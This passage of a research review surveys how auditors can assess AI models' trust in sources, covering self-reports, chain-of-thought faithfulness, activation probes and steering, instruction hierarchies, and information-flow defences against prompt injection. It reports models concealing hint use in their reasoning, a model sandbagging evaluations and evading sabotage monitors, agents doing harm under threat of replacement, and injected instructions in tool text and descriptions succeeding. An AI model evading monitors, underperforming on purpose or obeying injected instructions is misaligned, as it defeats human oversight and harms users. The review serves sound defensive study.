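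They then fitted a probe, a small model that estimates a property from a language model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimate correlated with the language model's actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the language model would state. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. So the activations contained usable information about the language model's chances of being right, but its stated confidence was mostly based on other information.

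Asking Qwen2.5-7B for an answer and its confidence together made the directions for confidence and accuracy less aligned. They were partly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, with a similarity of up to 0.26, but the similarity fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. A designer who needs a confidence figure should probably ask for it in a separate conversation. Miao and Ungar adjusted the stated confidence to agree with the internal estimate, which improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by a factor of four to seven. Much larger models may behave differently.

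### Chain of thought

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read this text as a self-report, even though no one asked the model for one. Developers also run programs called monitors that read the reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models report what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A with the hint, it had presumably relied on the hint, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention this. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4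 followed such hints much less often, which made the test less informative for newer models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a missing hint may mean the account is incomplete rather than false. A network does a great deal in parallel, and any description in words leaves something out. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help an auditor who wants to know whether the model deferred to the professor, because that is the part the account left out.

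*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a stronger reply. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that the model can't do without writing out the steps. A model can adopt the professor's answer without mentioning it. But if the hint gave the answer only as the result of a long calculation, the model would have to write out much of the calculation to use it, and a reader would notice. METR therefore asked whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggested that it might.

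This makes the chain of thought more useful for catching a complicated plan than for auditing trust. Believing a familiar website is a single step that a model can take without writing out its reasoning. A model can also write down a doubt that has no effect, as when it calls a source's statistics impossible and accepts them anyway. And what it admits in its reasoning may not appear in its answer to the user. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions while it reasoned. On their measure, it scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50, no better than chance, in its final answer.

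The scratchpad argument also depends on models continuing to write down what they need. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

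OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging if the flags were based on the model's actions, but if they were based partly on its reasoning, some of the drop could be due to Astra writing down less of it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought.

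Astra's looped architecture may make this more pressing. It passes the same text through some of the model's layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before writing anything. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

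### How an auditor can use a self-report

A self-report can help an auditor decide what to test. If the bank's model reports that age affected an offer, the bank can send it matching applications that differ only in age, which takes far fewer queries than testing every trait. The report only has to be more accurate than a guess to be useful here, and most of those Plunkett and colleagues collected were. A trait that the chain of thought mentions as a factor is worth testing in the same way.

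A model's denial that a suggestion changed its answer deserves less weight. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.5 named 55% of the suggestions that changed its answer and 23% of those that did not. If users' suggestions change one answer in five, the chance that a suggestion changed the answer falls from 20% to 13% when GPT-5.5 names nothing. The trained Qwen3-8B, tested on different questions, missed 14% of the suggestions that changed its answer and wrongly named 14% of those that did not, which would lower the chance to about 4%.

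The trained model could therefore help a company choose which answers to check first. For high-stakes decisions, Zhou and colleagues also recommend rerunning the model, leaving out each piece of information in turn. A company that relies on such reports has to test them again after every update and on each kind of source its model reads.

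## Finding trust in a model's internal activations

Miao and Ungar estimated a model's accuracy better from its activations than from its stated confidence. An auditor with access to a network can try the same with trust, by looking for a pattern in the activations that tracks how much the model relies on a source. If changing the pattern also changes the reliance, the auditor can act on the trust computation itself, which neither a fitted formula nor a self-report allows.

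### Probes and steering

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. To build the simplest probe, a researcher runs the model on two sets of texts, such as letters from applicants who repaid their loans and letters from those who didn't. The researcher then averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations.

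Suppose each list had only two numbers. The letters from reliable applicants average (4, 1) and the others average (2, 2), so the direction is (2, −1). To score a new letter, the researcher multiplies its activations by the direction, number by number, and adds the results. A letter with activations (3.5, 1) scores 2 × 3.5 − 1 × 1 = 6. The two averages score 7 and 2, which puts the halfway point at 4.5. Because 6 is above 4.5, the probe classes the applicant as reliable.

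Steering uses a direction to change the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

With α = −1, the letter moves from (3.5, 1) to (1.5, 2) and its score falls to 1. If the model now offers a smaller loan, moving along this direction affects the decision.

The probe alone could not have established that, because activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the answer. A probe could probably detect which font a scanned loan application used, even if the font made no difference to the decision. In terms of the four conditions, a probe shows that something is readable, but only an intervention can show that a description based on it is faithful. Steering has its own weakness, because a large α can push the activations to values they never take in ordinary use.

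Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a clear case of a readable signal that the model had not yet used. They showed vision-language models, which read images as well as text, screenshots of the same news articles under the names of eight outlets. In one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe perfectly separated the four reputable outlets from the four less reputable ones at every layer, including the first. The probe could do this just by recognising the names. When the researchers gave the outlets arbitrary labels instead, probes still learned those labels with an average accuracy of 64%.

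To find where an outlet's name affected the model's judgment, Liao and Cao copied activations from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's, one layer at a time. Copying had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, but at layer 19 it moved the model's credibility judgment 37% of the way from one outlet's to the other's. An auditor who relied on the probe would have placed the judgment about 18 layers too early.

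### Reading trustworthiness from product reviews

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) used only probes to look for trustworthiness. They took 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. They gave each account to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompted them to answer "high" or "low". They then trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the many small units in each layer that carry information between tokens, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. They found each probe's direction by logistic regression instead of by subtracting averages.

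The best probe agreed with the readers' ratings 66.9% of the time for Mistral, 66.5% for Llama and 61.8% for Qwen. Each figure is the highest of many hundreds, which makes it less impressive. The test set contained 280 reviews, a fifth of the total. If a thousand independent probes were right only by chance on 280 evenly split reviews, the best would still get about 60% right. The result for Qwen could therefore be mostly luck. The other two results are less likely to be luck, and probes on the combined output of whole layers also detected a signal, strongest in the middle and later layers.

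Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure how trustworthy a review seemed to readers, so a convincing fake would score well. Yeo and colleagues could also read the reviewers' joy and sense of fairness from the same activations, so a probe trained on trust may partly detect customers' happiness, which would be another form of leakage. They did not test whether changing the activations would change the models' judgments.

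### An analyst with impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, combined a large behavioural experiment with both kinds of internal evidence. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a single best estimate. In one scenario, a senior partner, an analyst at the firm, a bank and a customer of a start-up gave figures for the start-up's customer retention rate. The other scenarios concerned the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

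The main comparison concerned only how the analyst presented the claim. In the barest version, the analyst gave just a figure. In another, the analyst described a sensible method, with data on 2,400 accounts, and gave a plausible margin of error. In a third, the analyst described the method in the same words but reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, which is impossible with 2,400 accounts because an interval that narrow would need more than ten million. In other versions, the analyst described the sensible method without statistics or used technical jargon that didn't fit the task.

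They measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's figure − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the consensus and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. In one run, the other sources put retention at about 82%, the analyst claimed 49% with the impossible interval, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it would estimate 52% to 55%. Using the midpoint of 53.5%, the index is (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86. The model moved 86% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure just after writing that the interval was suspicious and that "Something seems off".

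This was a common pattern. The table gives the average index over the three scenarios when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. Its last two columns show the results when the researchers added a checklist to the prompt.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
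| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Without the checklist, adding impossible statistics to the sensible method produced about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics produced. Irrelevant jargon hardly increased the analyst's influence, so the models did distinguish between kinds of method. The pull of a precise-looking number does not fully explain the effect. When asked only which source they would rely on most, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the analyst who gave a bare figure.

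Disclosing a conflict of interest barely mattered. It changed the index by 0.02 on average, while a sensible method with valid statistics raised it by 0.45. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, the models responded strongly to signs of competence and hardly at all to a reason for doubting benevolence or integrity. (Some of the disclosures were only hints, such as a remark that the bank's analyst had priced the company's previous funding round.)

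### Whether the models could have caught the flaw

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's claim on its own and asked for a statistical review. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Whether the models detected the flaw depended on the scenario, so the argument that they had an ability they failed to use also depends on the scenario.

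All six models pointed out the impossible confidence interval in at least 95% of reviews. In the chat, some of them took it into account when weighing the analyst's estimate. The researchers calculated the analyst's share of the total influence on a model's estimate, which would be 25% if all four sources had equal weight. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share was 44% with the sensible method and no statistics. Adding valid statistics raised it to 66%, while adding impossible ones left it at 44%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern. These three models gave the impossible interval no credit in this scenario, although a careful reader would probably have trusted the analyst less for reporting it.

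The disease scenario gives the strongest support for the argument. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. Five of the six models named this flaw in 75% to 97% of their reviews, and GPT-5.4 named it in 20%. Yet for every model, the analyst was more influential in the chat with the impossible correlation than with the valid one.

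The advertising scenario provides less evidence of unused ability. Its flaw was a p-value of 0.00003 from a test with 3,432 possible arrangements, which can't produce a value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model identified this flaw in more than 23% of reviews, so most models may have accepted the statistic in the chat because they couldn't see the error.

### Doubts that changed nothing

The models seldom mentioned a problem in their written reasoning. In the retention scenario, they questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of their reasoning texts, depending on the model, and in 48% to 77% of those texts they went on to endorse the analyst. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the statistic in at most 6% of the texts. Claude Opus 4.5 called one interval "extraordinarily narrow" but described the same analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it exactly. In the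 disease scenario, it first noted that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting and later cited it as a strength.

The percentages are rough because a language model sorted these texts, and its labels for questioning agreed only moderately with a person's. But an auditor who read one of these doubts could easily take it as evidence that the audited model had discounted the source.

The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered several models' trust in impossible statistics, but usually lowered their trust in valid ones by a similar amount. The third addition, the checklist in the table, named the exact kinds of flaw to look for. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism and that no prompt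 made any model properly discerning.

Their figures support a milder conclusion, that the checklist helped every model tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap between the two was at most 0.10 without the checklist and at least 0.11 with it. But the analyst with impossible statistics also gained influence for OLMo and Qwen, and the two larger Claude models lost much of their trust in valid statistics. Writing such a checklist also requires knowing in advance what the analyst will get wrong.

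### What the activations added

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the models detect an impossible statistic while combining the sources but don't use that information, or whether they don't compute its validity in any general form at that point. The difference affects the fix, because a developer could strengthen a signal that already exists but would otherwise have to create one.

Pradhan and Goley trained difference-of-means probes on activations from layer 8 of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, taken at the end of the prompt. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by memorising particular words. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

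The probe for methodological style, which separated sensible methods from irrelevant jargon, scored 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo. The probe for numerical validity scored 0.52 and 0.56, and a more flexible probe did no better. The style probe was not merely counting technical terms, because a classifier that used only the density of such terms usually made reversed predictions when applied to a new scenario.

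Validity was much easier to read when the models saw the claim alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. But these averages count a consistently wrong probe as a success. A probe trained on the disease scenario ranked every valid retention claim as less valid than every impossible one, and the researchers scored this as 1.00 because reversing its ranking would remove every mistake. An auditor who didn't know to reverse it would have flagged all the honest analysts. The models apparently represented an interval that was too narrow differently from a correlation that was too high, without a shared signal for impossible numbers.

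A probe can score near 0.5 across scenarios even when the information is present in the model's activations. Within the retention scenario, a probe on OLMo could identify the impossible interval in the chat almost perfectly, perhaps from its extra decimal places, but the researchers could not find a signal that carried over to other kinds of impossible number.

They then tested whether the models used the information the probes could detect. In Qwen, they scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's description, restored the original activations layer by layer, and measured how much of the original estimate this recovered. The description had a large effect when the analyst stood alone and almost none when most of the others agreed. The recovery curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. A separate analysis of the model's parts found none that reduced the analyst's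 influence when the statistics were impossible.

This evidence favours the second explanation, though the interventions ran with written reasoning switched off and covered mainly one model. There may also be a kind of signal that the probes could not detect. Records from OLMo's training also support the second explanation. Over four stages, the difference in the index between sensible and irrelevant methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. The researchers suggest training models on material in which some premises are false and the model has to check them. The behavioural experiment had found the fault without access to the activations, but the internal tests gave a developer a reason to choose this training over another instruction in the prompt.

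### Steering trust up and down

Pradhan and Goley started from a particular failure. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a general control over how far an assistant trusts its user. They had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations based on competence, benevolence and integrity, the three properties that Lerman and Dover had also used. Each conversation ends with a request that depends on something the assistant can't verify, followed by a trusting reply and a distrustful one. In one conversation, a user wants a reference letter for a young gardener who, the user says, handled a project's money honestly. The trusting reply offers to praise the gardener's integrity, while the distrustful reply offers to write about his gardening skills and his experience of managing the money. Both replies help the user, so distrust here is different from refusal.

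Lasnier and colleagues learned the directions through training, one for each layer, instead of subtracting averages. They left the model's own parameters unchanged. They trained the directions so that adding them would make the trusting reply more likely relative to the distrustful one, and subtracting them would do the reverse. They trained on 1,800 conversations and tested on the other 200, using six models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. In all six, replies became steadily more trusting as α rose from −2 to 2. Another language model judged which replies were more trusting, and people agreed with it in 78% of the cases they checked.

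The researchers then applied the same directions to agents in three kinds of simulated safety tests. In the first, a user asked for help with a harmful task. In the second, the user's task was innocent, but a tool returned text containing hostile instructions. In the third, the agent learned that its company was about to replace or restrict it, and had an opportunity to do harm. The table shows results for selected models, in per cent.

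| Test | Model | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on harmful requests | Llama 3.1 70B | 11.2 | 25.5 | 42.5 |
| Progress on similar harmless requests | Llama 3.1 70B | 35.0 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Progress on harmful requests | OLMo 3 7B | 1.7 | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Progress on similar harmless requests | OLMo 3 7B | 7.2 | 30.3 | 37.9 |
| Hostile instructions that succeeded | Qwen3.5 27B | 7.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
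| Harmful actions under threat of replacement | Qwen3.5 9B | 1.7 | 21.0 | 33.7 |

Lowering trust reduced harmful behaviour in all three kinds of test, but it could also lower scores on harmless requests. Llama's score fell by 56% on harmful requests and 22% on harmless ones, which suggests that it became more careful about the right things. OLMo's scores fell by 80% and 76%, so at this strength it had largely stopped being useful. A milder setting, α = −1, was safer to use. It reduced the success rate of hostile instructions against Qwen3.5 27B from 33.6% to 20.8%, and the model's score on harmless requests hardly changed. On four tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use, average scores stayed within 2.7 points of normal at strengths of −1 and 1.

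The safety tests above added the directions to both the user's messages and the text that tools returned. The most useful result for an engineer is that lowering trust only in the user's messages did not make hostile instructions in tool outputs less successful. Against Qwen3.5 9B, their success rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%, possibly because a model that relies less on the user relies more on its tools. Lowering trust in the tool outputs as well reduced the rate to 1.1%. A developer could therefore set trust separately for each source, which the coding agent with the poisoned bug report needs.

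Raising trust mainly made models more willing to carry out harmful requests. It did not generally increase the serious harm that agents did on their own initiative. This fits the idea that the directions affect how much models rely on others rather than a general tendency to behave badly.

### One control for three properties

The conversations cover competence, benevolence and integrity, but Lasnier and colleagues trained one set of directions on all three together and report no separate direction for each. A developer can use this method to raise or lower a model's trust in a user, but can't lower its estimate of the user's honesty without also changing its estimate of the user's skill. An auditor who sees that trust is low can't tell which of the three is responsible.

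Lasnier and colleagues caution that successful steering does not prove that trust has a unique direction, or one separate from related concepts. In three of the models, they compared their trust directions with directions for refusal and sycophancy. The cosine similarities averaged below 0.02 in absolute value, and steering along the refusal and sycophancy directions did not reproduce the effects on the safety tests. This makes it less likely that the trust directions are just refusal or sycophancy under another name. They acknowledge that the trust directions may still include something like general doubt, since a distrustful reply often adds a caveat.

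Their own results support this caution. They trained a second set of directions to act on the assistant's reply as the model writes it, instead of on the user's message. Both sets changed trust to a similar degree, yet they were almost perpendicular, with similarities between −0.06 and 0.17. So at least two quite different changes to the activations can make the same model more trusting. An auditor who monitored only one could miss a change in trust made through the other.

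It is also uncertain whether the directions can measure a model's trust. The researchers suggest monitoring them, but their experiments pushed the activations along the directions and did not test whether unsteered activations predict how much a model will trust a given user. Pradhan and Goley, by contrast, read methodological style from the activations and showed that the analyst's words affected the estimate, but did not steer along the style direction itself.

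### When a prompt does more than steering

Liao and Cao did steer along the direction they had located for news outlets. They asked each model whether the page came from a credible, trustworthy news source and compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" and "no". Changing only the outlet's name from the *New York Times* to the *National Enquirer* moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's odds from about 550 to 1 in favour of "yes" to about 100 to 1 against. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, although it wrongly placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*.

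Much of this reliance on the name is reasonable, especially since the question was about the source, but it becomes a problem when the name outweighs the evidence in the article. In another test, the researchers wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same articles. The outlet's name affected the judgment about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality, and a reputable name was enough to make a suspicious article seem credible.

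Steering reduced this excess reliance by 41%, and it also worked for outlets the researchers had not used to find the direction. A prompt designed to counter the bias reduced it further, without access to the activations. Liao and Cao present steering mainly as evidence that the model uses the direction, and that evidence holds even if a prompt is the better remedy.

A company that only wants its model to pay less attention to a brand should therefore try a prompt first. It would have to test the result, because Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any source made little difference, and Pradhan and Goley's prompts often lowered trust in good evidence along with bad. An advantage of steering is that a developer can apply it to one tool's output and leave everything else alone. Lasnier and colleagues did not compare this protection with that of a well-written prompt,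 so it isn't yet clear how much access to the activations helped.

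## Rules about whose instructions an AI system follows

Steering can make a model less willing to obey text that a tool returns, but a company may want a firmer rule, such as never treating anything in a bug report as an order, however official it looks. An instruction hierarchy is a rule of this kind that ranks the parties that can instruct an AI system and determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Developers can train a model to follow the ranking or enforce it with ordinary code outside the model. An auditor can read that code line by line, but a trained rule is as hard to read as anything else in a neural network.

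### Ranks, orders and facts

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, define the hierarchy formally. Every message has a rank that depends on its source:

system > user > conversation history > tool

The system rank belongs to the developer's system prompt, and the tool rank covers anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. The model should follow only the active instructions:

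active instructions = all instructions − those that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction

Whether a message contains an instruction depends on the situation. Suppose a company's system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and an outsider emails an employee to ask when the next product will come out. If the employee asks her assistant to summarise her new emails, the question is only data, and the assistant should report it. If she asks the assistant to answer them, the same question becomes an instruction to give the date. Giving it would violate the system prompt, so the assistant can reply but must leave out the date.

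Suppose the email asks the assistant to forward the whole inbox, and no higher-ranked instruction mentions forwarding. The definition still rules this out, because Kariyappa and Suh define a conflict to include any action that the higher-ranked parties haven't authorised. The model therefore has to judge what "summarise my emails" authorises, which it can't work out from the ranks alone.

A higher-ranked party can also delegate its authority. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that tells an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The assistant should then follow the checker's decisions even though they arrive through a tool. A web page that claims to be a permission checker has no such authority.

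The ranks apply to instructions, not facts. A user outranks a hospital's web page, but the assistant should still believe the page about the safe dose of a drug. Models can also get this wrong. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested models on cases where motion sensors correctly recorded what a person was doing but the person claimed to be doing something else. The models sided with the person at least 88.8% of the time.

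### How often models follow the ranking

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt prohibited. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a tool returned text containing a conflicting instruction. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranked instruction, with each type of rule weighted equally.

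| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 is much easier to redirect through a web page than Claude Opus 4.6, but only the tests of tool conflicts show this. A company that tested only conflicts between system and user would have rated the two models about equally.

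The models resisted instructions in tool text to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but they resisted instructions to misreport what the tool had returned only 45.4% of the time. An assistant that never takes a forbidden action could still badly mislead someone who asks about a drug dose by misreporting a tool's output. In a sample of 10,000 passes on tool conflicts, a language model acting as judge found that 79% also completed the user's task fully and another 17% completed most of it, so the models did not pass mainly by refusing to work.

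Developers can add a warning to the system prompt that tool text is untrusted. The most detailed warning raised average compliance on tool conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied by model. Compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 but only from 31.6% to 35.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Anyone can read this plain-English warning, but it only shows which rule the developer wanted. An auditor has to test the model to find out whether it follows that rule.

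The ranking also omits tool descriptions, which tell an agent what a tool does before the agent uses it and are usually written by the tool's supplier. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed identical malicious instructions either in a tool's description or in the text the tool returned. Models that their developers had trained for agent work followed the instructions 53.3% of the time in the description and 6.7% of the time in the returned text. Nine of the ten models tested were more vulnerable to instructions in the description. Testing only returned text would therefore miss the larger weakness.

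### Inside a model that sides with the user

When a model follows the wrong party's instruction, behavioural tests can't show whether it detected the conflict between instructions. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, examined models' activations to find out. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. They tested eight models, putting one instruction from each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Simple programs could check which instruction the model had followed.

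Every model followed an instruction more than 94% of the time when nothing opposed it. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of trials, with Llama-3.1-8B the lowest. To measure the effect of rank alone, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and recorded how often each model followed the first. Three models, including Gemma-4-31B, obeyed an instruction more often when it came from the system prompt. For two models, the position made almost no difference. Both Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B obeyed an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt, the reverse of what a hierarchy requires.

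Just before Llama-3.1-8B began its answer, a probe predicted with 0.97 accuracy which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only the conflicting instructions' types and wording reached 0.80. A model can therefore contain a readable signal and still usually do the wrong thing, so an auditor who found the signal could not conclude that the model follows the hierarchy. The signal also doesn't show that the model recognises the developer's authority and then overrides it. The researchers trained the probe to predict which instruction the model would follow, and any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must represent that difference somewhere.

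Balp-Straffon and colleagues then used steering to change the outcome. They trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding this average to the activations raised compliance with the system prompt on those conflicts from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 0.156, so the best direction for reading the decision had little effect on it. They counted only coherent answers. Without that restriction, compliance under one setting appeared to reach 0.276, but 98.3% of the answers were repetitive loops.

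The improvement is substantial but narrow. The researchers tested each of the four conflicts both ways, and in two of these eight tests compliance stayed near zero. They used the same conflicts to find the directions and to test them, and all four concerned format or style. Nobody has shown that the same change would make Llama-3.1-8B keep a password secret.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) suggests that the same model responds to claims of majority support rather than to rank. Zeng compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts inside a single user message, where the text attributed one instruction to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority. Zeng then traced how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the answer. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases, while the majority's contributed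 at least as much as the minority's in 71.0%. Yet the two instructions pushed the first word in opposite directions more often in the system-user conflicts (25.6%) than in the majority-minority ones (16.4%). The model seems to have detected the conflict of rank more often but resolved it worse. A hostile message could exploit this by claiming that experts or most people agree with it.

Zeng also tried to extend the model's tendency to follow majorities to the system prompt, by steering with the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of conflict. In a small test on one question, steering shortened the answers whether the instruction to be brief came from the system prompt or the user, so it had not taught the model whose instruction to prefer.

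A failed probe can also mislead. Syed and Yasaei found that simple linear probes could not recover the signal that distinguished malicious from harmless tool descriptions in two large models. But when they copied activations from one kind of prompt into the other, the models' outputs moved in the expected direction, so the information was present and affected the output in a form the probes could not detect.

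### Where the reasoning breaks down

For models that write out their reasoning, Kariyappa and Suh traced each failure to the step where it occurred. A model may miss a relevant instruction, find the instructions but rank them wrongly, or reach the right conclusion and then write an answer that violates it. In one case, a user asked a model for its instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, but its answer included the access code.

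The type of failure varied with the model and the length of the conversation. When the conflicting instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B mostly ranked them wrongly. As more unrelated exchanges separated them, it increasingly missed the system's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules came mainly at the last step. Developers can use these findings to decide what to train, since training a model to find old instructions won't help if it already finds them. However, the diagnosis relies on written reasoning, which can omit what drove the answer, so Kariyappa and Suh treat it as fallible evidence.

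They also found that models notice conflicts much more reliably when that is their only task. In one test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma's compliance fell from 61.7% to zero as the number of exchanges between the two instructions rose from one to eight. When asked separately whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, Gemma answered correctly almost every time.

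One proposal is to use a second run of the same model as a monitor. One version checks incoming messages while the main run is working, and another reviews the draft answer. The draft-reviewing version reduced violations of ordinary rules by 81% to 99% in three models, but it made a typical answer take 48% longer. It also gave unnecessary warnings on 20.8% of harmless safety-related requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monitors did less well against attackers who adjusted their messages after each failure. The better one cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%. The message-checking version had flagged nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, so the main run had received a warning but followed the attacker's instructions anyway.

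### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) avoids this problem by having ordinary code decide whether an action may go ahead. It is one of several designs based on information-flow control, an older technique that labels data by origin and tracks the labels through a program. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how these designs work. Suppose an employee asks her assistant to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, and one of the emails contains hostile instructions.

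1. A planning model reads the employee's request and writes a plan as program code: fetch the emails, summarise them, send the summary to the manager. It hasn't seen any of the emails, so they cannot influence the plan.
2. The system fetches the emails and stores them in a variable, a named container that the planning model can refer to but not open. It labels the contents as untrusted and records who may read them.
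3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The summary goes into another variable and inherits the labels of the emails.
4. Before the system sends anything, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. If the action complies, the system carries it out. Otherwise the system blocks it or asks a person.

The labels combine by fixed rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

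*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which uses the same separation. FIDES has two short basic policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted material. Data may be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

In the example, the employee decided to send the summary and supplied the manager's address, so the hostile email can't redirect the message. It can still affect what the summary contains, and the manager may receive a false account of the project. The code limits whose instructions the assistant follows but not what information it accepts as true. The coding agent with the poisoned bug report needed the same distinction.

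### What the code guarantees

If the labels and policies are correct, untrusted text cannot trigger a prohibited action, however persuasive it is. Auditors can read the policy and check that every action passes through it. They don't need to know why the model proposed an action, because the code's decision doesn't depend on the model's reasons. Trained defences offer no such assurance. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attacks bypassed a combination of two such defences every time.

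Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. When they switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. Hiding the data is therefore not enough without a policy check before each action.

The guarantee has several limits:

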